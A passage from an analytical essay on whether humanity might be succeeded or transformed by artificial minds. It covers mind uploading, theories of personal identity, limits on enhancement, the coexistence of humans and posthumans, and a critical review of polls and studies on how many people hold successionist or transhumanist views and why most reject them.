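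Proof that machines are conscious also would not settle how many votes they should have. If every conscious mind had one vote, and a program and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber humanity after 33 days, since 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion. Whoever could pay for the most computers would then control elections. Humans and machines could instead share power as separate communities, each with a veto over proposals to end its own existence, so that machines could not vote humanity out of existence however many copies they made.

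## Does merging with machines avoid replacement?

Many transhumanists think that humans can avoid replacement by becoming the successors themselves. Altman and Musk have both recommended merging with machines for roughly this reason. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) defines transhumanism as seeking the "continued evolution of human life beyond its current human form". Merging avoids replacement only if a particular person could survive the change. It also matters what would happen to everyone who declined to merge.

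### Emptying the skull

Moravec expected machines to overtake people, but he did not want to miss what came next. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, complained that a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries to us in baby talk. Genetic engineering would not help enough, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second. Moving the brain into a robot body would preserve the same slow brain. He therefore imagined an operation that takes the mind out of the brain while the patient is awake:

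1. A robot surgeon numbs the patient's skull, opens it and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain.
2. The hand scans the top few millimetres, mapping their chemistry and recording the signals between neurons.
3. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and runs it on a computer beside the table. The program gets the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
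4. The patient presses a button that sends the program's signals to the rest of the brain in place of the tissue's. The patient can press and release it repeatedly, and should notice no difference.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything, and moves down to the next layer.
6. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand and the old body dies. After a moment of darkness the patient opens a new pair of eyes.

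In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec describes another version, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about a hundred neurons. A brain with a hundred billion neurons contains a billion such clumps, so replacing one a second would take more than thirty years. To finish sooner, the surgeon would have to replace a great many at once.

The story is so persuasive because the patient never seems to die. But the button tests less than it appears to. If the program sends exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will say exactly the same things, and so would report no difference even if some of their experience had gone.

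In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that experience would survive gradual uploading. Otherwise, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between full consciousness and none. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see only in black and white, say, while sincerely describing the colours of the room. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a mind could work perfectly and be so wrong about its own experience.

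Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, but they walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would behave normally. His argument is weaker against someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue, since that person would expect consciousness to fade. He also assumes that a program can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters to the mind, which nobody has yet shown.

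### One mind, two copies

Even if the machine is conscious, it might not be the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes two main families of theory. On physical views, a future being is you if it has your body or is the same living organism. On psychological views, it is you if its memories, beliefs and intentions come from yours through a chain of causes. Moravec's patient dies on physical views and probably survives on psychological ones. Derek Parfit thought we should care less about which view is correct.

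In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth while another builds an exact replica on Mars. After several years of apparently safe trips, the traveller tries a new model that leaves his original body intact but damages his heart. With only days to live, he talks to his replica over a video link. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. It seems clear that they are two people, since when one pinches himself, the other feels nothing.

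Now suppose that the scanner destroys the original as before, but two receivers pick up the signal and each builds a copy. The theories give these results:

| View | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Physical continuity | You die | You die |
| Psychological continuity, without branching | You survive | You die |
| Parfit | About as good as ordinary survival | About as good as ordinary survival |
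| Moravec's "pattern identity" | You survive | You are both, until they diverge |

(Some psychological theorists require a normal cause, such as a living brain, and would say that you die in every case.)

The phrase "without branching" avoids a contradiction. Both copies continue your psychology equally well, but you are one person and they are two, so you cannot be identical to both. Most psychological theorists therefore say that you survive only if nobody else continues your psychology equally well. Strangely, this means that you live if one receiver breaks down but die if both work, so you would have a reason to sabotage the second receiver. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters, because if one copy is as good as survival, an extra copy can't turn the journey into a disaster.

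Moravec compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books print it. He thinks that killing one of two identical copies of a person immediately after the copying would destroy nobody, but that killing it after a year of separate life would be murder. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. But people seem importantly different from texts, because a text cannot feel pain, and if someone burns the hand of one copy of a person, only that copy suffers.

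Parfit (1987), in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, shows why identity can be an empty question by imagining a range of operations, each replacing a different share of your cells with exact duplicates. At 1%, the person who wakes up is plainly you, and at 100% they seem to be only a replica. If there must always be a definite answer, a few cells somewhere in between make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever find out which cells they are. Parfit compares this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules but different founders. Once we know all that, whether we call it the same club is only a choice of words.

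Someone who agreed with Parfit could have Moravec's operation without much fear, provided the machine was conscious. But they would also have less reason to insist on *becoming* a successor. If what matters is how much of a person's psychology continues, a separate machine that inherited half of someone's memories and projects would preserve part of what mattered. Transformation and replacement would then be two ends of a scale. An AI that learned from everybody's writing would be near the replacement end, because hardly anything in it would come from any one person.

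### Does it help to go slowly?

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that a person cannot survive by being copied. She told Nautilus in an interview that uploading would "not be a route to digital immortality but suicide". Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, discusses a novel in which a man with an inoperable brain tumour pays a company to upload him to an android. He expects to wake up cured, but after the procedure he is still dying. The android takes his legal identity, and the company sends the man to the Moon. Schneider suggests that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. If so, the man on the Moon is the real customer, and uploading would appeal only to people who wanted a replacement for themselves.

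Her example involves scanning a whole brain at once. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that we could reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement without expecting to survive scan-and-copy. For Weber, the difference is in how a thing's earlier states cause its own later ones. In Moravec's operation, the old part of the mind keeps working with the new part at every step, whereas a scanner only makes a record from which someone builds another mind.

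Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this distinction. Two changes to Moravec's story make their position more plausible. The surgeon could work faster, taking an hour, then a second, then a thousandth of a second, until the operation hardly differed from scanning and destroying the brain. Or the surgeon could keep the removed tissue and reassemble it. The rebuilt brain would wake up and insist that it was the patient, so there would be two claimants. Moravec avoids this only by having the surgeon throw the tissue away. Weber's side could answer that a very fast operation leaves the two parts no time to think together, but the case of the rebuilt brain is harder to answer.

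Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, recommend "metaphysical humility". Philosophers have disagreed about personal identity for centuries, and an experiment would not settle the question, because an upload would believe it was the original whether or not it was. They provisionally advise people to choose biological enhancements over ones that replace brain tissue. They also want regulators to require that customers learn about the dispute, as they do about a drug's side effects. Chalmers is more hopeful about uploading, but he too would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain.

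In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar treats uploading under this uncertainty as a bet. Uploading kills you if machines cannot be conscious, and if they can, you gain only whatever an upload's life offers beyond the long and healthy life that he expects medicine to provide by then. He concludes that it is rational to refuse. The bet looks better to someone with a week to live and no treatment, who has little to lose. It would also look better to a healthy person if an upload's life were enormously more valuable than a human one, but Agar doubts this for a separate reason.

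### How much enhancement is too much?

Agar accepts moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement, which raises important abilities far beyond what is possible for humans today. He argues that some values are relative to a species. A being that could absorb every novel in a second might get nothing from reading aloud to a child. It might have other pleasures that were valuable for it, but the person who became it would have lost things that were valuable for a human.

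Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up, which suggests a reply. Children lose interest in toys they once adored, and few adults wish they had stayed six. But parents know from experience that adult life is good, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about posthuman life.

A greater difficulty for Agar is that moderate steps add up. If each generation had a memory 5% better than its parents', memory would double in about 14 generations and become a hundred times better in about 94, which would take well over two thousand years. No one would undergo a radical change, and each generation could value the things that suited it. Agar's argument is therefore a stronger objection to changing one person very fast than to having very different descendants.

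De Garis's Terrans regard an advanced Cyborg as simply an artilect, and his estimates of computing speed help to explain why. By his estimates, ten atoms of a future computer would compute as fast as a human brain. A speck of 10<sup>18</sup> atoms, about twenty millionths of a gram of carbon, would be 10<sup>17</sup> times as fast as the brain it was attached to. If computing speed determined what a being was, such a Cyborg would be almost entirely artilect.

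Moravec agrees that the boundary would disappear, but he welcomes the change. In *After Life* he calls a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot" and says only "human chauvinists" would prefer one to a better robot.

However, these huge ratios do not show which part is in charge. A phone does arithmetic billions of times faster than its owner, who still decides whom to call. A Cyborg could remain human in this sense if the brain continued to set the aims. Terrans would still have reason to worry, because they could not tell from outside whether the brain or the machine was setting the aims, and the brain might gradually leave more of its decisions to the machine, which would always answer first.

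### The people who say no

If everyone alive had Moravec's operation and it worked perfectly, every person might survive, but no *Homo sapiens* would be left. Until now the reverse has happened, with every generation dying while humanity carried on. So proof that individuals could survive a merger would not be proof that humanity could. In his hostile essay *Uploading*, Filiss calls the procedure perhaps the "most perfect (if unintentional) method of wiping out the human race ever devised". He also quotes Moravec's 1993 admission that the resulting mind could "in no sense" still count as human.

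More likely, some people would merge with machines and others would refuse. Moravec imagines uploads who can turn a dial and think a thousand times faster. A three-month court case would seem to them to last 250 years, so the two groups would find it hard to share a legal system, let alone a government. Turner and Schneider mention the more ordinary danger that only the rich could afford enhancement. In a 2013 paper, Agar raised the possibility that radical enhancement would create beings with a higher moral status than ours. It might then be permissible to sacrifice us for their sake, as many people think it permissible to sacrifice laboratory animals for ours. People who believe that all persons have equal moral status would deny this, but the enhanced might not share that belief.

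Letting people choose freely whether to enhance themselves also protects them less than it seems. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows why. Applied to enhancement, it could describe a hundred people who differ in how many others must enhance themselves before they will too. The first needs no one else to do it, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person's decision brings in the second, and eventually all hundred enhance themselves. Nobody is forced, but ninety-nine of them would have stayed as they were if everyone else had.

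A small change in one person's willingness can also change the whole result. If the person who was willing to enhance after one other had done so had instead waited for two, the process would have stopped after a single enhancement. Rules that make refusal easier, such as a ban on employers requiring implants, could therefore have a large effect if they came early, but they would do little for the last few people to hold out.

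### Climbing or falling

The poet and critic Adam Kirsch thinks transhumanists have more in common than they realise with people who would welcome humanity's disappearance. In an essay for The American Scholar, he describes antihumanists, who think our destructiveness makes us less deserving of existence than animals or even rocks, and who would not consider a world without people a tragedy. Transhumanists agree that *Homo sapiens* will disappear, he writes, but expect this to happen "by climbing instead of falling". His example is the philosopher Toby Ord, who loves humanity for its "capacity to flourish" rather than for being *Homo sapiens*, and thinks that reaching our full potential would probably transform us.

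Torres goes further and accuses transhumanists who want to become posthuman of being pro-extinctionists too. Torres doubts that our species could live beside a posthuman one for long, partly because of competition for resources and partly because posthumans might decide on moral grounds that we should no longer exist. Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

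In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies to Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* and to another critic, Adam Becker. His main argument is that new forms of life need not wipe out the old ones, which also applies to Torres's doubts about coexistence, though he does not mention Torres. Bacteria survived the evolution of complex cells, and birds flourished alongside mammals. Ćirković adds that most living transhumanists do not consider human extinction necessary or desirable, and that a world without our bodies could still contain our values. Actual extinction would end all further choices, whereas posthumans could go on making them. In his view, ordinary humanism and transhumanism are much closer to each other than to antihumanism.

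He is right that antihumanists and transhumanists want very different things. Ord works on preventing human extinction, and an antihumanist would see little good in a galaxy full of uploaded minds. Kirsch's grouping is accurate only about the fate of the species, and captures little of what each side thinks would make the future good.

The biology is less reassuring, because bacteria survived partly by living in ways that complex cells do not. A closer comparison is with the other human species that existed when *Homo sapiens* began to spread out of Africa. All of them are gone, though Neanderthals left some DNA in many people alive today. Scientists still disagree about how far our ancestors were responsible. Uploads would need electricity rather than food, and might prefer to live in space, so they could leave us more room than we left the Neanderthals. Ćirković shows that coexistence is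 possible and Torres gives reasons to fear that it would not last, but neither has good evidence about how beings that do not yet exist would behave.

Ćirković also makes his case easier by defining transhumanism very broadly, as any view on which people can rationally improve the human condition. That definition includes Agar and probably most doctors, so it is unsurprising that few transhumanists in this sense want our species to end. The question is more serious for the smaller group who fit More and Vita-More's definition, which involves going beyond the human form. The broad definition also weakens Ćirković's claim that humanism must eventually turn into transhumanism or antihumanism, since a society could use vaccines and repair genes while forbidding Moravec's operation.

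Part of the dispute with Torres is over what the word "extinction" means. Palaeontologists call it "pseudoextinction" when a species changes so much that they give its descendants a new name, although its line never died out. If humanity slowly became posthuman in this way, choosing between "extinction" and "survival" would be rather like deciding whether Parfit's club was the same club. But if some people refused to change and then lost their land or their lives to posthumans, it would make no difference to them that the posthumans had human ancestors.

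Ćirković's hope that our values would continue depends on how quickly the new beings would change. Moravec expected uploads to edit their own minds, beginning with their tendency to get bored, and to swap memories until they remembered mostly other people's experiences. Suppose an upload replaces 1% of its remaining original character each year it experiences. After eighty years it still has about 45%, which might be close to how much of their character people keep over an ordinary lifetime. But at a thousand times human speed, eighty years take about a month, and after one calendar year less than one part in twenty thousand would remain.

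An upload could guard against unwanted changes to its mind better than a person can. It could save an early copy of itself and wake the copy from time to time to ask whether it approved of the changes. But these checks would take time, and uploads that made them would fall behind those that did not.

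## How many people hold these views?

Very few people seem to want artificial minds to replace humanity, but the evidence for any particular number is poor. Much of the evidence writers cite is about other things. Counting people who know the word "transhumanism" would include some who disagree with it and miss some who agree but have never heard the word. People who expect machines to take over may dread it, and people who want a brain implant may be appalled by a world without humans. To count successionists, a pollster would have to ask directly about replacement.

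None of the polls described below does this. A good question might be: "Suppose AIs could live happier lives than humans. Would it be good or bad if they eventually took our place and no humans were left?" The question would also have to say how humans died out, since someone might accept the voluntary childlessness Shiller describes and still be horrified by a massacre. It would need a "not sure" option too, because most people have probably never considered the matter.

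Rare opinions are also hard to measure. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public opinion on being human in 2035 topline* (2025) describes a typical national poll of 1,005 US adults, conducted in July 2025, almost entirely online, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. If 1% of Americans wanted AI to replace humanity, a sample of this size would include about ten of them. But in any survey some people misread the question, click at random or answer as a joke. If 3% of everyone else said yes for such reasons, the poll would show about 4% in favour, and about three-quarters of those respondents would not actually hold the view.

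### What people know and expect

In *Human enhancement and personality*, Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer (2022) make the reasonable guess that the general public may not know transhumanism as a movement, but that most people have probably heard of human enhancement from the news or television series such as *Black Mirror*.

The debate about AI and extinction reached a wide audience only recently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic led millions of people to discover that AI experts routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. People who had only just learned this presumably had not been hoping for humanity to be replaced. But the panic is weak evidence about the public as a whole, because calm people post less.

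Many more people expect AI to surpass us than want it to replace us. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that most of the 1,770 US adults surveyed by Yahoo and YouGov in October 2025 thought AI would overtake ordinary people's abilities. The headline is more definite than the article, which adds only that AI may "maybe even one day destroy us all". These are forecasts, and someone who makes a gloomy forecast is more likely to oppose succession than to support it.

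Americans are also becoming more pessimistic about AI. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, so many of the new pessimists may have had no opinion a year earlier. But people can worry about AI's effect on their jobs or electricity bills without having any view about posthumans.

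### Superintelligence and control

Polls about superintelligence are more relevant. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. According to the headline, people want a law to stop superintelligence "from ever being achieved", but the article describes a question about whether regulation should aim to delay it. Many people might support a delay but oppose a permanent ban.

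Other surveys found similar majorities. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, questioned 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023 for its AI, Morality and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, surveyed 2,000 US adults. Of these, 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

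The people in that 5% and successionists are different groups, so the figure isn't an upper limit on the number of successionists. Most people who want AI quickly probably want cures, money or victory over China. Faggella wants to slow down until people know how to build a worthy successor, so he could truthfully have given the same answer as the cautious majority. The AIMS results also show that people can oppose creating a kind of mind and still want to treat it decently, since 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

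Beliefnet reports a survey in which 41% of young voters supported giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy decisions, while 49% strongly opposed it. Among young conservatives, support was 55%. About 35% would have let an AI command all the world's largest militaries, and more than a third would have let one replace the Constitution and the Supreme Court.

If these answers are sincere, control succession has far more support than the polls on superintelligence suggest. But trusting an AI more than Congress, as these young people do, is not the same as agreeing to let it replace humanity. The stated purpose in the military question was to reduce deaths in war, so those who agreed were hoping that AI would look after humans, which Scott Alexander calls handoverism. The respondents may also have been expressing disgust with politicians, and the summary does not mention whether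 voters could take the power back.

### Do people want to be enhanced?

Surveys on enhancement are better than those on succession, and they bear on transformation. The Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults in November 2021 whether the widespread use of several technologies would be good or bad for society:

| Technology | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain chips to process information faster and more accurately | 13% | 56% | 31% |
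| Gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| Robotic exoskeletons to increase strength for manual work | 33% | 24% | 42% |

When Pew asked what people would want for themselves, 20% said they would definitely or probably want the brain chip. About half would want gene editing for their own baby. In an earlier Pew survey, from 2013, 38% said they would want medical treatments that let them live to at least 120, and 56% said they would not.

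Support falls as the technology moves from preventing disease to changing the mind. The brain chip is a modest enhancement compared with Moravec's proposal to move the whole mind into a machine. The thirteen per cent of US adults who favour the chip still amount to more than thirty million people, so a mild form of transhumanism has a large minority behind it, though few of them need share any of the successionists' views.

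AIMS asked about more radical changes, and in 2023 roughly seven in ten respondents supported a ban on robot-human hybrids. The survey also asked how much moral concern people felt for exact digital copies of human brains. We can learn from the answers whether people would want uploads to be treated well, but not whether they would want to become uploads themselves.

Grinschgl and her colleagues asked 199 people, 148 of them university students, to list the consequences of four enhancement technologies, including uploading. Independent raters then scored each answer from negative to positive. Answers about drugs that change personality and about genetic selection were more negative than answers about electrical brain stimulation and uploading. This does not show that uploading is popular, because participants were not asked whether they approved of it, and the question told them that the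 upload would be true to the original and make them immortal. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person, so the question assumed a favourable answer to a disputed point. Grinschgl and her colleagues also report that earlier reviews found public attitudes to enhancement "rather negative" overall.

### Members, voters and cryonics customers

Organisations' membership figures are firmer than poll results, but they are tiny. The World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, counted several thousand members in the late 2000s, including people who had signed up for free. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, had roughly a thousand members by the early 2020s, compared with about seventeen million Mormons worldwide. The US Transhumanist Party claimed 880 members in November 2019.

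The party's founder, the writer Zoltan Istvan, ran for president in 2016 and toured the country in a bus shaped like a coffin, but no state printed his name on its ballot. In California's 2018 primary for governor, he received 14,462 votes, or about 0.2%.

Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future doctors will revive them. In the mid-2020s the two largest, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, had about 3,500 living members between them and had preserved about 500 people. Alcor charges around $200,000 for a whole body, which many members cover with life insurance, while the Cryonics Institute charges $28,000.

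If nobody belonged to more than one of these groups, they would have about ten thousand members in total, or one in every 800,000 people on Earth. Pew's figure for brain chips implies that over three thousand times as many people in the United States alone hold at least one characteristic transhumanist opinion. Membership is therefore a very poor guide to opinion, since most people who favour something never join an association for it.

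Votes are also a poor measure of how many people hold these views. Istvan ran in California as a Libertarian, so some of his voters were probably choosing the party, and some people who liked his ideas may have voted for a candidate who could win. Natasha Vita-More won a local office in Los Angeles in 1992 on a personal platform of transhumanism, but she ran with the Green Party, whose supporters may have had little interest in becoming posthuman.

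None of these figures measures a wish for humanity to be replaced, and some count people who want nearly the opposite. Someone who pays for cryonics wants to go on living, and a Mormon transhumanist hopes that technology will help bring about the resurrection of the dead, much as Fedorov did. Cryonics sign-ups also depend on price, relatives' feelings and whether people think the procedure will work, so they can miss people who want to live far longer.

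### De Garis's audiences

The most striking evidence that successionism might be popular comes from de Garis. At the end of his talks he usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk" that they might decide to wipe us out. He reported that the vote usually split about 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. He concluded that the world would divide just as evenly, which would make the artilect war he predicted more bitter.

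He gives no dates, places or numbers of voters, so nobody can check the result. But even if he remembered it perfectly, the people who chose to attend were not typical. Suppose that only 5% of the public would vote yes, and that these people are twenty times as likely as everyone else to attend a talk about godlike machines. For every hundred people in the population, the five supporters then count as much in the audience as a hundred ordinary people would, and the other ninety-five count as ninety-five:

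share voting yes = (5 × 20) / (5 × 20 + 95) ≈ 51%

The 40% result would require supporters to be about 13 times as likely as non-supporters to attend, and the 60% result would require them to be about 29 times as likely. These ratios are large but not absurd, because most people never go to a lecture on AI, and the audiences include many people who build AI or hope to.

The talk may also have changed people's minds, since voters had just heard de Garis describe both the artilects and the war. He noticed that most people were as ambivalent as he was, but he let them vote only yes or no. If everyone in a room is torn, a vote may come out near 50/50 even though nobody holds a strong opinion.

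De Garis also does not ask his audiences whether they want humanity to be replaced. He tells them only that artilects *might* wipe us out, not how likely this is. He would count as Cosmists both a person who thought extinction was likely and welcomed it, and a person who voted yes because she thought the risk was one in a million and expected artilects to cure cancer. The second person would change her vote if he said extinction was certain. At most, the votes show that many people interested in AI would accept some risk to create something magnificent, and the companies now building advanced AI are making much the same bet.

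### Five to ten per cent of AI developers?

People who argue about succession online often say that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept the replacement of humanity. The estimate comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who opposes such a replacement. In his 2024 essay *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch wrote that a surprising number of people he had met seemed fine with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. He thought they made up more than 1% of AI developers and perhaps as many as 10%. He based this on his memory of conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

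This is evidence that such people exist in the field and that Critch did not have to look hard to find them, but it is much weaker evidence of how many there are. If he had talked to 300 people and fifteen of them held the view, the estimate from a random sample would be 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. But this was not a random sample, because these people had ended up discussing the end of humanity with a researcher who worries about it. Someone who cheerfully says humanity should die out is also easier to remember than someone with more ordinary goals.

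Critch's figure could also be too low, because developers have reasons to hide the view. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) gives the example of Michael Druggan, who announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of things he had posted about his "stance on AI philosophy". People might admit the view to a colleague in private but not to a pollster, so a formal survey could produce a lower and less accurate figure than Critch's.

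Critch also uses "successionism" broadly. He includes people who accept extinction because they hate humanity, have fallen in love with an AI or think of machines as our children. But he also includes people who care more about their own goals than about what happens to everyone else, and compares them to tobacco companies that get rich by making people ill. Such people may be dangerous, but they do not think a world of machines would be better.

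The numbers have grown as others have repeated them. According to AI Frontiers, Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think we should accept extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior. If the two groups do not overlap, they total 15%, well above the highest figure in his 2024 essay. The article cites no survey for either number. It also argues that utilitarians hold many of the leading positions in AI safety, citing examples of who married, lived with or worked with whom, but concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction.

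In a separate estimate, Critch expects that between 1 and 10% of *all humans* will gradually come to tolerate an economy that no longer needs people, and that this minority will gain power as the economy changes. This is a forecast, and he gives no data on current public opinion.

Critch's judgement of what other people believe is also open to dispute. A reader commenting on *AI 40 a vision from Vitalik*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, complained that Critch had presented a remark by Schmidhuber as approval of human extinction when it "literally says nothing about human extinction being good". If Critch did misread the published remark, the mistake is understandable given Schmidhuber's other remarks about humanity's place, but Critch could have misread conversations in the same way.

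Larger surveys of AI researchers do not show how many hold these views, because they mostly collect forecasts. In one from 2023, about 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes "such as human extinction". That wording classes extinction as a bad outcome, so a successionist who expected and welcomed replacement by AI would have had trouble answering.

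### A small number in high places

Supporters and opponents agree that the view is rare. Faggella admitted this to Carson in New York, though he had good reason to make his movement sound bigger. On the other side, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that most people do not raise successionist objections and simply don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill their families. Neither source gives data, but their agreement is some evidence that they are right.

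The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier thinks the small number is misleading. He says that many AI researchers regard the preference for people over AI as a "mind virus", and that the few who believe humans should get out of the way are "positioned in stations of great influence". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes him from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. In a passage that Slashdot reproduces, Price himself calls the view "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers.

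Lanier knows the industry well, but he is also one of its best-known critics, and he does not say who these people are or how many he has met. Among the public examples, Sutton has great prestige but, as Landymore points out, does not run a large technology company or design its models. Page did run one, but we know his opinion only second-hand. We also cannot tell from the guest list of Faggella's symposium how many of the laboratory employees there agreed with him.

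Influence also matters more than numbers only if other powerful people do not object. A commenter on Critch's essay argues that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of the world's economic and political power. The polls make this plausible, since there is no sign that politicians and investors favour extinction much more than other people do. The commenter thinks it will be harder to get these people to agree that humanity is heading towards extinction, and on which policies would prevent it. If that is right, a few successionists in the right jobs could have a large effect without converting anybody, so long as everyone else thought they were just building a better product.

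## Why do most people dislike the idea?

Most people would probably oppose replacing humanity with machines, but the polls do not show why. The closest psychological research looks at what people think of mind uploading and how bad they think human extinction would be. Both are relevant, because uploading is a kind of transformation and complete replacement would involve extinction, but neither is quite the same as being succeeded by artificial minds.

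### The scientist who woke up in a computer

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants in total. Everyone read a story based on Moravec's operation. A scientist puts tiny machines into his body, and they replace his neurons one by one while copying each neuron's function to a computer. When they finish, his body goes limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a scale from 1 to 7.

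Two of the studies were experiments in a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki. In the first, 160 visitors each read one of four versions of the story, in which the scientist moved his mind to a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the second, with 221 visitors, his heart either stopped or kept beating, and the story either described how he felt afterwards or left this out. None of these changes detectably affected how strongly people condemned him. But the first experiment had only about forty people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In the second, the scientist's brain stopped in every version, so anyone who thinks a person dies with their brain would have had the same objection to all of them.

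The main findings are correlations. People condemned mind uploading more if they cared about moral purity, which includes decency and chastity, and less if they were keen on science fiction. Both results appeared in all four studies, including online surveys of 268 Americans and 303 Finnish students. In the two studies that measured sexual disgust, people who were easily disgusted by things such as overhearing strangers having sex also condemned uploading more. Disgust at germs and dirt was not linked to condemnation.

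In the student survey, approval was 0.14 points lower on average for each extra point on the seven-point purity scale, after allowing for sexual disgust and interest in science fiction. Students at opposite ends of the scale would therefore differ by an average of 0.84 points (6 × 0.14). The three measures together explained about 9% of the variation in approval. In the library experiments, longer lists of measures explained up to about a third.

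When Laakasuo and colleagues asked people how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, the average answers were below 3 out of 7, which suggests that uploading does not strongly disgust people on average. People who are easily disgusted tend to object more, but the researchers suggest that they may be objecting to the treatment of a mind as an object. We also don't know whether science fiction makes people more accepting, since those who already like such ideas may be the ones who read it.

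Participants who were more anxious about death approved of uploading slightly more, perhaps because they saw it as a way to go on living. The paper also reports more approval among people who condemn suicide, but its methods section describes a scale on which high scores mean *accepting* suicide. If that description is correct, the people who accept suicide are the ones who are more tolerant of what the scientist did.

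### Souls and significance

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave nearly the same story to 1,007 English speakers and asked what they thought happens after death. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.58 among people who thought the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. The midpoint is 4, so even those who believed in an afterlife were almost neutral on average. The study shows which groups disapprove more, but not that most people disapprove.

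Participants also rated statements about the meaning of their lives, such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". Those who felt their lives mattered approved of uploading less, whatever they believed about the afterlife. The correlation was −0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in approval. De Garis's Cosmists start from the opposite feeling, that human concerns are pathetic beside the size of the universe. People who do not share that feeling have one less reason to want something grander than humanity.

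One explanation is that people who expect an afterlife or a lasting legacy do not need to live on digitally. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that this does not explain why they would condemn uploading, since people with good eyesight do not need glasses but don't condemn others for wearing them. Believers may also think that only God should decide when a life ends, or that uploading violates the natural order. The study did not test either idea, and the researchers had not planned these analyses before collecting the data. Since the scientist's body dies in the story, some participants may also have been judging what they saw as a suicide.

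### Would you use it yourself?

A second group of psychologists did not find the same pattern for purity. Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, asked 257 German speakers, with an average age of 29, whether they would use eight methods of improving their minds. The methods were drugs, brain stimulation, gene editing, brain implants, uploading and three kinds of training, such as memory exercises. The researchers had predicted that people who valued purity would be less willing to use any of them. These people were less willing to do the training, but no less willing to use the group of methods that included uploading. The result for training disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, personality and other differences.

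This is the opposite of what we would expect if purity norms make people want to keep technology out of the body, since memory exercises do not enter the body. But the result does not refute the earlier one. The researchers asked people only about their own choices, and someone might refuse to upload herself but see nothing wrong in a scientist doing it. They also averaged uploading with four other methods, which could hide an effect specific to uploading. In *The shallow of your smile*, a study of devices that change how a person's voice sounds, people who valued purity were slightly *more* accepting, though this could be chance (p = 0.064). Valuing purity therefore doesn't seem to make people hostile to new technology in general.

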